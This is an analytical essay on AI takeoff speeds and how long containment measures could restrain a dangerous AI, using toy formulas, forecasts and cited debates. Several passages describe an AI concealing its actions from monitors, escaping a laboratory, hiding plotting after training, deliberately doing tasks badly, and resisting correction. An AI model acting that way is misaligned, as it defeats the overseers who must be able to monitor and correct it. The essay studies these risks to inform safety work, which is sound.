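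A trend can also become very steep without any discontinuity. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against an exponential trend in ship size, it came about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. A takeoff in which each improvement speeds up the next might follow such a curve. The people guarding the AI systems would then run out of time even though each system arrived when the trend predicted.

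Steady progress can still produce a sudden jump, as the transatlantic flight of 1919 shows. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, they crossed it four times as fast as the fastest liner. An AI's ability to escape from a laboratory might develop in the same way. Escape could require several skills at once, and an AI could improve steadily at all of them for years without coming close to escaping until the last skill was good enough. Grace notes that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles. People restraining an AI would likewise do better to test each skill separately than to count failed escapes.

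AI Impacts reviewed the main arguments that AGI would be an exception to gradual progress, including recursive self-improvement and the possibility that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. It found none of them convincing, partly because feedback loops rarely lead to runaway growth, as Hanson had also argued, but it still considers the question open.

### From gradual progress to useful restraint

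None of this is yet an argument for restraints. To get from gradual progress to the conclusion that restraints are worth building, one needs four further claims:

- The first AIs able to do catastrophic harm will be only moderately superhuman, so good restraints can hold them.
- AIs will show their faults while people can still correct them.
- AIs under restraint can help with the research that makes later ones safe.
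- People will respond to the trouble they see.

Few authors have stated the whole argument. Barnett came close in 2019 with his idea of having existing AIs watch new ones, and so did Hanson in 2008 with his idea of slowing AIs down near human level. Most others make one or two of the claims, and readers draw the conclusion about restraints themselves.

Most of the first claim comes from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. If merely very powerful AI comes some years before incredibly powerful AI, there will be a time when dangerous systems are not yet overwhelming. But the essay is about growth and military power, and he doesn't argue there that anyone could contain such systems. His weaker AI would be transforming the economy, so it would be hard to isolate, and it could already be past the restraint limit.

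The claim that faults will show early has more support. Buck Shlegeris (2022) makes it in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, which is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing, so the few people who already worry about it will have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, he argues, many parts of the problem will already have appeared in weaker systems that threaten nobody's survival, and companies will work on them for commercial reasons.

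Shlegeris concluded from this that people who worry early should work out which parts of the problem companies will neglect, and concentrate their research on those. He described this as an odd collaboration across time with a larger group of later researchers, who will be in charge of powerful systems and may not be careful enough. He doesn't mention restraints in the piece, but his argument helps the case for them, because a laboratory can repair a restraint only if it learns that something is wrong.

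Ngo had thought that settling the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky would make relatively little difference to AI safety work, since both expected a takeoff far faster than most people did. Shlegeris thought the answer determined many very basic things about the work. Shlegeris seems closer to the truth, at least for restraints. The few years Christiano describes would look fast to an economist, but they are long enough to find a fault, fix it and test the repair on the next system, which could not be done in the hours Yudkowsky describes.

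Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was more optimistic. In August 2019 he put the chance that advanced AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it at very roughly 90%, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. His main reason was that gradual development would probably let people correct AI systems in use, and that researchers would fix safety problems as they came up. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he again expected people to see many of the problems. Shah doesn't say that AI systems need confining, but his argument depends on researchers being able to change a faulty AI even if it resists, and restraints might keep that possible for longer.

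Shlegeris also gives some support to the claim that AIs can help with safety research. He expected developers to use their current systems to check new ones because this was an obvious step, though he was less sure they would use such methods to their full potential. A restrained AI is a harder case than the ordinary products he had in mind because it might do the task badly on purpose, so its developers would have to spend time checking its work. Since 2023, a research programme on restraining models that may be misaligned has grown out of this general view, with Shlegeris as one of its leaders.

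If both claims are true, a year with dangerous but restrained AI is worth more than a year before such AI exists. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar comparison in setting out a case for the position of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one and more likely if AGI comes soon, so it is worth giving up time now to have more time during takeoff. This is a gamble for anyone who relies on restraints, because the loss of time now is certain, while the time gained later is useful only if the restraints hold and somebody does the research.

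The last claim, that people will respond, is about politics as much as engineering. Christiano expected that "probably everyone is already freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that someone who expects a slow takeoff should put more effort into steering governments and companies. A single careful team might do everything right in a fast takeoff without lobbying anyone, but in a slow one many companies will have dangerous systems, and some may be careless. Even if people are alarmed, they may disagree about the cause of the trouble, or fix only the fault that embarrassed them and carry on.

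Some people who expect gradual progress draw nearly the opposite conclusion about restraints. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tells the researcher Ajeya Cotra that everyone should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. He thinks many proposed safety measures make the world more fragile, because nobody gets practice dealing with loose AIs while the measures work, and if they fail, the first loose AI people meet may be very strong. If weak models spread instead, he argues, people can build up defences against them gradually.

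His advice suits AI below the danger threshold, where the world can survive an escape and learn from it. Above the threshold, a single escape could be catastrophic, so people would still need restraints no matter how much they had practiced with weaker models.

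## The reply that gradual progress does not save restraints

By 2025 Yudkowsky's case no longer depended on a fast takeoff. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published that year with his colleague Nate Soares, argues that building a superintelligence with today's methods would end in human extinction. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the book's online supplement, calls it decently likely that an AI will improve itself into a superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But they write that their argument only requires AIs to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. They think speed mainly affects how soon people have to act, and that if a fast takeoff is possible, nobody can safely wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything.

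Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky record a September 2021 discussion in which Yudkowsky already allowed for a slower start. He and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, divided takeoff into a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, AI becomes much more capable as developers scale it up. At the edge, it becomes able to improve itself all the way to superintelligence, and during the fall it does so. Yudkowsky thought the slide might last months or "maybe even a couple of years", but he did not expect the fall to take years.

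If dangerous AI improves gradually over two years, restraints might be useful for that long. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him have four reasons for thinking that people would gain little from restraints even then.

### Smooth measures and abrupt gains

Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's claim that before an AI transforms the world, a slightly worse one will already have done so. He argued that AI can improve smoothly by some measure while the ability that matters arrives abruptly. A precursor with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the effect. He suggested that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was a working aeroplane that just flew more slowly.

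His most relevant example for restraints is an AI that is learning to hide its actions from the staff who monitor it. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it does will not try to escape, because it doesn't want to get caught, but one that can hide everything will. The staff might watch a series of AIs, each slightly better at concealment than the last, and see no escape attempt until one has succeeded. Years without a visible attempt would therefore not show that their monitoring worked.

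Economic growth might give no warning either. Yudkowsky expects roughly normal growth until AI kills everyone, because regulation and slow adoption limit what AI can add to the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if getting permission to sell it takes years, but such delays wouldn't hold back an AI that can act without anyone's permission.

The book's supplement adds that nobody knows how close today's AI is to such a threshold. It may lack only one piece, such as better long-term memory. In 2022 Soares gave the name "sharp left turn" to a sudden gain in generality, after which an AI's abilities carry over to many new fields but its good behaviour does not.

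Christiano answers, as in his essay, that a slightly worse version would come first. He says in Yudkowsky and Christiano that an AI able to foom in a day would arrive years after one able to foom in a month. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are and takes about a year to become twice as useful. He sees no reason why this should happen only once AI can double its ability in ten seconds.

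Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and considered Codex, an early coding assistant from OpenAI. Christiano thought its income might quickly reach some figure below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that someone who makes no definite predictions should not later claim that events have proved him right. The complaint is fair, and the lack of definite predictions also means that years of smooth progress can't do much to refute Yudkowsky's view. Soares wrote that Yudkowsky seemed confident that the first "scary" AI would differ in kind from its predecessors, but had not yet made his reasons explicit.

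Tallinn offered some evidence that the edge is not very sharp. Humans have been stuck near it for at least ten thousand generations, despite strong evolutionary pressure to cross it. Yudkowsky himself thought the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff was that AlphaGo lost one of its games to Lee Sedol, since a program far past human level should have won them all.

Christiano's answer works well for abilities but not for concealment, because there a smooth rise in ability produces a sudden change in behaviour. As with escape, testing AIs' skill at concealment directly works better than waiting for them to attempt it, as long as they try their best in the test.

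### Lessons that may not carry over

Yudkowsky thinks a developing AI will probably go through a stage of plotting openly against its makers, when it has worked out that it would gain by taking over but not that it should hide its plans. Gradualists hope for this kind of warning. But Yudkowsky expects the makers to train the AI until the plotting stops, and then to have trouble telling whether its goals have changed or it has learned to hide them.

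Trying many remedies can make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has twenty remedies, of which one gives the AI better goals, four teach it to hide its plotting and fifteen do nothing. If the staff try them in random order and stop as soon as they see no more plotting, there is an 80% chance that the remedy they chose only hides it. In that case the weaker AIs will have an excellent record, and the staff will discover the mistake only when an AI is strong enough to win. Yudkowsky suggests that even then the AI might wait, unnoticed, to raise its chance of winning from 90% to 99.9999%.

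*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* rejects this sharp division between the time before an AI can win and the time after. If AI improves continuously, people with AIs to help them also get better at defending themselves and at research on controlling AI. The non-review calls the division anti-empirical, because people who accept it can dismiss any good result as evidence from the "before" period. A commenter on the non-review agrees that a world where mistakes are survivable differs from one where they are deadly, but thinks the two may be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

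Some experience with using AI to supervise AI is also encouraging. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic methods of this kind had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. But this experience comes from AIs that could not have taken over, so it can't settle the disagreement.

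Restraints solve only part of this problem. They let staff study an AI that would be dangerous if it got out. Such an AI is much closer in ability to the first AI able to win than a harmless one is. But an AI that knows it cannot get out has the same reason to behave well as a weak one. Lessons about restraints should carry over better than lessons about goals. If staff find and close a gap in a computer's isolation, the next AI can't use that gap, whatever its goals.

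### Wasted warnings

Even a clear warning is useful only if people act on it. Christiano expected widespread alarm before incredibly powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky replied by pointing to Covid-19, which had killed six hundred thousand Americans by September 2021. Yet he thought American institutions had changed very little, and he saw no sign that Congress had taken it as a warning to prepare for a serious pandemic.

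On another page of the supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares add the example of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Researchers still debate whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. They argue that even a remote chance that a leak did so should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but as of August 2025 the work continued largely unrestricted.

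They expect warnings about AI to be harder to interpret. AIs have already tried to escape in laboratory tests, but only occasionally and in contrived situations, and most people were not worried. A disaster that alarmed everyone would probably involve a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligence would not fail in public. People might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that they must quickly build a better AI for defence.

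Institutions sometimes do respond quickly. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Less than a year later, Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Covid itself is a mixed example, since regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the outbreak, much sooner than usual.

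Part of the difference may be whether anybody has a plan ready. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists this among the things that decide whether a crisis leads to new policy. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. Their example is that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

The Covid argument is stronger against relying on governments than against restraints inside a laboratory. Staff who find that an AI has got round a restraint can often repair the restraint the same week, without waiting for Congress. They may also learn more easily from a failed restraint than from a misbehaving AI. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares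 say that AI companies can't learn this way because nobody understands what goes wrong inside an AI, but people design restraints and can usually find out what failed. The record on Covid is more worrying when a rival company uses no restraints at all, because that is when governments matter most.

### Postponing the need for good goals

Even if the restraints hold for several years, the staff learn from them and governments pay attention, the AI's goals still have to be good by the time the restraints fail. Supporters of temporary restraints accept this. In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky imagines developers who see the danger and stop to work on those goals. He expects them to fail, and he expects somebody else to go ahead if they won't. He says everyone still dies even if the AI first makes its owners rich for a while.

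*Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a similar argument about a takeoff that starts much better. In its scenario, AI is more or less aligned or controlled at first, defensive technology makes it harder for a bad AI to foom, and the Earth becomes a protected zone. But the AIs' economy is too fast and complicated for ordinary people to take part in. The essay predicts, with only moderate confidence, that ordinary humans and most of their interests will die out within a few decades, whereas Hanson thought people could live in such a world as pensioners.

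The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book critically, gives the gradualist's answer in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He writes that present alignment research may well be insufficient, but asks how anyone can be confident that it will stay insufficient when researchers have help from AIs near human level and extra time from control measures. He favours doing many things that each help a little, including slowing the intelligence explosion.

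Restraints only postpone the problem of goals, but so would the halt to frontier AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to impose. A worldwide halt could last for decades, far longer than anyone expects to restrain a dangerous AI, so it is the better choice if the work on goals needs decades and governments will agree to stop. MacAskill thinks such an agreement is extremely unlikely. If he is right, a few years of restraint may be the most time anyone can get.

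### Davidson's short gradual takeoff

Even on their own assumptions, gradualists may also have less time than they would like. Christiano imagined an AI that doubles the speed of AI research. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three. Tom Davidson's January 2023 draft report for Open Philanthropy works out a gradual takeoff in much more detail. Astral Codex Ten compares the report's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is very steep.

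Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AGI, which he defines as AI that could do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

In the model, AI's ability depends on "effective compute", the amount of calculation used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of tasks. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year between those two levels, and perhaps a hundredfold. Growing 10,000-fold takes 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one.

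The growth is so fast because better AI attracts more money for chips and research, and also does some of the research. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would have automated 20% to 40% of tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the tasks it still can't do. Davidson handles this with a standard formula from economics. In a simplified version, with one kind of task for humans and another for AIs, research output is

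*Y* = (*h* *H*^ρ + *a* *A*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *H* and *A* are the amounts of work that humans and AIs do, *h* and *a* are the shares of the two kinds of task, and ρ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of the other. Davidson set ρ at −0.5, which means not very easily. If the shares are equal and the amount of human work stays the same, a hundred times as much AI work produces only 3.3 times the output, and no amount of AI work can produce more than four times. But if the human share is only 10%, the limit rises to a hundred times. Research therefore speeds up most when AI takes over the last few human tasks.

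Davidson gave these probabilities, on the condition that somebody builds AGI by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI needs 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The estimate of about three years comes from the first column. The second column measures takeoff from when AI can do 20% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson expected this to happen earlier, so takeoff lasts longer by that measure.

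He thought the step from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless people chose to go slower, which he said they definitely should. His main reason was that a company that had just trained an AGI could run a great many copies at once, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Astral Codex Ten's account gives an example with 100 million copies, in which doubling the quality of AI software takes four million years of one researcher's work. The copies could do that work in about two weeks if they never got in one another's way, but they probably would, so the example assumes about a month.

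The two sides disagree less on this step than their labels suggest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argues in *The Problem* that AI with human-level generality will probably lead to superintelligence quickly. It notes that in some fields AI spent little or no time at the level of the best human professionals before far surpassing them.

How long restraints stay useful depends on where in this sequence AI becomes dangerous. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. If AI becomes dangerous near that point, it does so late in his three years, and restraints might be useful for only a year or two before superintelligence arrives. The useful period could begin earlier, because an AI might be able to cause a catastrophe before it could take over. Davidson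 also gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy outside AI research. In that case, much of the warning Christiano expected from economic growth would be missing.

People can lengthen the period by keeping AIs out of AI research, but they have to be careful how they lift that restriction. Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI progress, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing. For example, a laboratory that kept its AI out of research for five years and then lifted the restriction overnight could cause the jump that gradualists don't expect.

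These are forecasts from 2023, and even then Davidson said his probabilities were "still very much in flux". Some of his assumptions quickly became outdated. He guessed that investors would fully recognize AI's potential in about 2034, which Astral Codex Ten found far too conservative later in 2023. If AGI needs much less compute than Davidson assumed, takeoff should be faster, as the last column of the table shows.

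After the 2025 book appeared, MacAskill gave a more modest estimate than many. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress at current rates would happen in one year. Improvements that would now take three years would then take between seven months and a year. He also gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger acceleration.

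## What sets the length of the useful period

How long restraints would stay useful depends on how fast AI improves, how far it has to improve between the danger threshold and the restraint limit, and whether people raise the limit in the meantime. MacAskill's best guess of three to five years' progress in one year covers only the first of these factors.

### A simple formula

The following model is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a result from the literature. Suppose a single number measures an AI's ability, and let *D* be the number of times it must double to get from the danger threshold to the restraint limit. AI's ability doubles *a* times a year. People also improve their restraints, so the restraint limit doubles *r* times a year. When *t* years have passed since AI reached the danger threshold, AI is *at* doublings above the threshold and the limit is *D* + *rt* doublings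 above it. The restraints fail when these are equal, so

useful period = *D* / (*a* − *r*) years

if *a* is greater than *r*. Otherwise AI doesn't reach the limit while those rates last. With *D* at 4, the results are:

| AI's ability | Restraint limit | Useful period |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | Fixed | 28 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | Fixed | 16 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every year | 24 months |
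| Doubles every day | Fixed | 4 days |
| Doubles every day | Doubles every year | 4 days and 16 minutes |
| Doubles after 4 months, then after 2, 1 and 0.5 | Fixed | 7.5 months |
| Jumps by 4 doublings at once | Fixed | None |

Seven months and four months are close to the doubling times that METR and others have measured for the time horizon. Four doublings is an arbitrary choice, because nobody knows how far apart the danger threshold and the restraint limit are.

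An extremely fast takeoff is enough by itself to make the useful period short. If AI's ability doubles every day, even doubling the strength of the restraints every month extends the period by only about three hours. To stay useful for a month, the restraints would have to hold an AI about a billion times as able as the first dangerous one.

At lower speeds the other two quantities matter just as much, and a faster takeoff can even have a longer useful period. Restraints that can hold only one doubling last 12 months if AI doubles once a year, while restraints that can hold eight doublings last 16 months if AI doubles every two months. Improving the restraints lengthens the useful period most when they nearly keep pace with AI. If AI doubles three times a year and starts four doublings below the limit of what the restraints can hold, the useful period is two years if that limit doubles once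 a year, four years if it doubles twice, and eight years if it doubles two and a half times.

A longer useful period is not always better. Suppose vaccines and better-protected computers raise the danger threshold by two doublings. If AI doubles every four months, it becomes dangerous eight months later, but the restraints still fail on the same date, so the useful period shrinks from 16 months to eight.

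### Doublings that get shorter

AI that helps with AI research may make each doubling shorter than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI doing all of this research, if the returns to research stay at past levels and no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

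With this kind of acceleration, strengthening restraints adds less time. In the table's example, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, restraints that can hold through four doublings last 7.5 months. Restraints that can hold through eight last only two weeks longer, and no restraints of fixed strength last more than eight months. If every doubling took four months, going from four doublings to eight would add 16 months.

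Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a gentler version, using central estimates from Chan and colleagues. If *A* is the quality of an AI's software, it grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^1.39

An exponent of 1 would mean steady doubling. At 1.39, each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before. In the example, the first doubling takes 3.9 months and the equation gives infinity after 16.65 months, so it must have stopped being realistic by then. If one doubling of software quality counts as one doubling of ability, restraints that can withstand four doublings last 11 months, and those that can withstand eight last less than 15.

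The equation treats progress as smooth, but Li and colleagues mainly study what happens if improvements come at random times. If each one raises the software's quality by 1%, there is a 90% chance that the infinite point comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles the quality, the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. A laboratory that planned for the average could therefore have far less time than it expected.

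People may also notice the acceleration too late. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial rate. If each improvement is 1%, this observer needs 6.6 months on average to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with no more than a 5% chance of error. If the restraints last until the fourth doubling, that leaves about four months before they fail. If each improvement instead doubles the software's quality, the observer needs to see nine improvements, but the restraints fail at the fourth. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are not forecasts, but real staff would see much less than this ideal observer.

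A single jump of four doublings leaves no useful period, even if AI had hardly improved for decades before it.

### Ability is not one number

The formula treats ability as one quantity, but an AI has many skills, and a restraint has to withstand particular ones. Suppose an AI could escape from a laboratory either by hacking the computers there or by persuading a guard. It needs two more doublings of hacking skill, which take six months each, and five more doublings of persuasiveness, which take five months each. The restraints fail after 12 months, when the AI can hack the computers. It would need 25 months to become able to persuade a guard, so training the guards better doesn't lengthen the useful period until someone secures the computers.

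Chan and colleagues think AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as computer security and mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. This would help people restrain an AI if the field were mathematics, but not if it were computer security.

An October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, defines a "capability–control gap" that resembles the distance in the formula:

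*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Here *C*_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences. *C*_control is the capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems, so it covers much more than external restraints. Sienicki and Sienicki say that there is no common scale for the two quantities, and that scoring each from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. They use the equation only as shorthand. In practice they expect assessors to keep a separate requirement for each way control could fail, because a good total score can hide one serious weakness.

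They also warn that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Under the formula, if AI starts four doublings below the restraint limit and doubles three times a year while the limit doubles once, the restraints still hold for two years. A narrowing gap does not prove safety either. Suppose AI is already two doublings past the limit, and the limit starts growing half a doubling a year faster than AI. The gap then narrows for four years before the restraints hold again. Judging a restraint therefore requires knowing how much margin it has left and whether that margin is growing or shrinking.

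### Rounds of repair

The formula gives a length of time, which Barrett and Baum's fault tree leaves out, but that time is valuable only if people use it. One measure of its value is how many times staff can find a fault, fix it and test the repair before the restraints fail.

A round has no standard length. Closing a gap in a computer's isolation might take a day. A repair that requires training a new model will take much longer. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently last three months or more. If each round takes three months, there is time for nine complete rounds in 28 months, five in 16 months, two in 7.5 months, and none in four days.

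Accelerating progress is worse than these counts suggest. In the 7.5-month example, the second round ends after six months, just as AI completes its second doubling. The last two doublings together take six weeks, which is too short for another round. The staff therefore learn nearly everything from systems weaker than those about to get past the restraints.

Davidson (2024) gave a similar warning to Anthropic's staff in a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. He said progress might speed up just when extremely dangerous abilities were emerging and alignment methods that had worked before were ceasing to work. A laboratory in that position would have to fix its methods more often than before, with less time for each fix.

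Sienicki and Sienicki call it "control lag" when AI systems change in important ways faster than people can assess the changes and respond. They point out that this lag need not be disastrous, since existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can delay releasing a system until its safeguards are ready. A developer who always did this would be setting the speed of AI to suit the restraints. Competition discourages such delays, but the option to delay makes *a* partly a matter of choice.

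In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much safety research is enough. He models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI and doing safety research. In his scenario, safety research must make the final system about 57 times less dangerous to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a set ceiling, which means halving the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.

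If this amount were right, it would fit into a useful period of 24 or 28 months but not one of 16 months. The scenario relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. His safety research also includes work on an AI's goals, and restraints only provide time for that work.

### Whether AI can help restraints keep up

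If AI speeds up the work on restraints as much as it speeds up AI itself, the limit might keep rising fast enough for restraints to hold. AIs could certainly do much of this work, but as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, how much time they have matters even if they do all of it.

Chan and colleagues expect AI's effect on attack and defence to differ between fields. In computer security, AI could speed up both equally, because both are largely digital. In biology, AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Restraints on AI are partly digital. AI might find and repair weaknesses in a laboratory's software as fast as another AI learned to exploit them, but it would do much less to speed up training guards, moving computers into a secure building or passing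 a law that makes rival laboratories take the same precautions. Chan and colleagues also say that reliably using AI systems for oversight remains an unsolved problem, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

Li and colleagues treat this as a race between AI's capability and people's capacity for oversight. AI does the research on both, with a fixed share of its work going to oversight. They find that the outcome usually depends on how quickly each kind of research yields results, not on the size of that share. For each kind, this depends on how much progress extra labour adds and how fast the remaining problems get harder. If oversight compares badly with capability on the balance of these two properties, it eventually falls too far behind to catch up, whether it gets 10% of the work or 90%, and if it compares well, it eventually pulls ahead. The share affects the final ratio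 of oversight to capability only if the two are exactly matched on this balance.

Li and colleagues say their result isn't an argument against spending more on oversight, because it describes the approach to the infinite point, and a restraint has a limited job to do before then. In their model, if half of AI's research work goes to something other than capability, the infinite point also comes later, after roughly 44 months instead of 16.65. That delay alone would lengthen the useful period a great deal, and the work on oversight might raise the restraint limit too.

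### Time before and during takeoff

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out Altman's case for giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it. That case depends on a later takeoff being less likely to be slow.

One reason is coordination. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most took the risk seriously. They might agree to slow down at a dangerous stage, while the larger and more varied group that would exist later might not. The other reason is that a takeoff that starts early may have less unused computing power to draw on.

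The trade also requires time during takeoff to be worth more than time before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* suggests that this is true for three kinds of work:

- Safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems only once those systems exist.
- Governments tend to regulate in response to something they can see, and then need time to draft and approve the rules.
- People learn to live with AI, and to protect themselves from it, by using it.

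One commenter guessed that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research as time before it, mainly because some of the field's early assumptions had turned out to be wrong. The argument that time during takeoff is more valuable also applies to work on restraints, since staff need dangerous systems to test the restraints on.

Gan's model helps to show what this depends on. It compares early and late pauses within takeoff, so it doesn't directly measure the value of time before takeoff. An extra month of safety research reduces all the danger still ahead, but the laboratory also spends another month with its current AI. The value of the month is

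*v* = *mA* − *w*

where *m* is how much protection the month adds, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of the extra month itself. *A* starts at 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. With *m* at 0.086 and *w* at 0.002, a month at the beginning is worth about 0.117. Late in the takeoff the current AI is already dangerous and there is less danger left to prevent, so after 15.9 months of an 18-month takeoff an extra month does more harm than good.

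In Gan's basic scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is the very beginning. Moving research computing power to safety during such a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps noticeably only if later systems make safety research much more productive and early lessons go out of date. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause begins in the tenth month. Even then, the chance of catastrophe is 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% for a pause at the beginning.

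Whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones affects when time is most valuable. If they mostly do, there is little reason to give up time now. People who think these lessons are nearly worthless should want most of their time with strong systems, but they also have the most reason to doubt that the restraints will hold long enough to use it.

Another commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more control over when takeoff starts, so by hurrying they could lose the years before it and still get a fast takeoff. The commenter thought hurrying would be fatal if a fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, but might raise humanity's chances from 5% to 50% if spare computing power largely determines the speed and alignment is only tricky. Those figures are guesses, but they show how much the case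 for hurrying depends on why takeoff would be fast.

### Unused computing power

If companies stop training larger models for two years but keep buying chips, they can restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped, and progress may then be faster than it would have been without the pause. This is the main objection to pausing in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff*, which calls the unused capacity a compute overhang. It suggests that a leading laboratory might do better to use this capacity as it becomes available, though that would bring AGI closer.

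The formula shows when faster progress after a pause would cancel the pause's benefit. Suppose AI doubles three times a year, the restraint limit doubles once a year, and the limit is four doublings above AI's level when AI reaches the danger threshold. Without a pause, the restraints fail 24 months after AI reaches the threshold. If developers pause AI for six months at the threshold but keep working on restraints, the gap grows to four and a half doublings. If AI then resumes its old pace, the restraints fail 33 months after it reached the threshold. But if the unused computing power lets AI double four times a year after the pause, they fail after 24 months, the same as without a pause. At five doublings a year, they fail after 19.5 months, which is 4.5 months sooner than without a pause.

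A pause does harm in this way only if AI later overtakes the path it would have followed without the pause. In Gan's model, computing power alone does not make that happen. On any given date, a laboratory that paused has the same chips it would have had otherwise but a weaker AI to help with its research, so it partly catches up but never gets ahead. By his equations, if a laboratory pauses for a year and then resumes at full effort, a takeoff that would have taken 18 months takes about 11, or about 23 including the pause.

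The pause does shorten the useful period in this model, but by much less than it delays the danger. Suppose AI reaches the danger threshold halfway up Gan's scale of ability and the restraint limit at the top. At full speed, the second half of the scale takes 2.9 months. After a year's pause at the beginning, it takes 2.1 months but starts six months later. The pause therefore adds six months before the danger threshold and removes a little over three weeks after it. This is a good trade unless a month of the useful period is worth more than seven months before it. A commenter on the 2023 argument guessed at a worse trade, in which a pause adds six months now but removes three later. Anyone who accepts that guess should oppose the pause if later months are worth more than twice as much as earlier ones.

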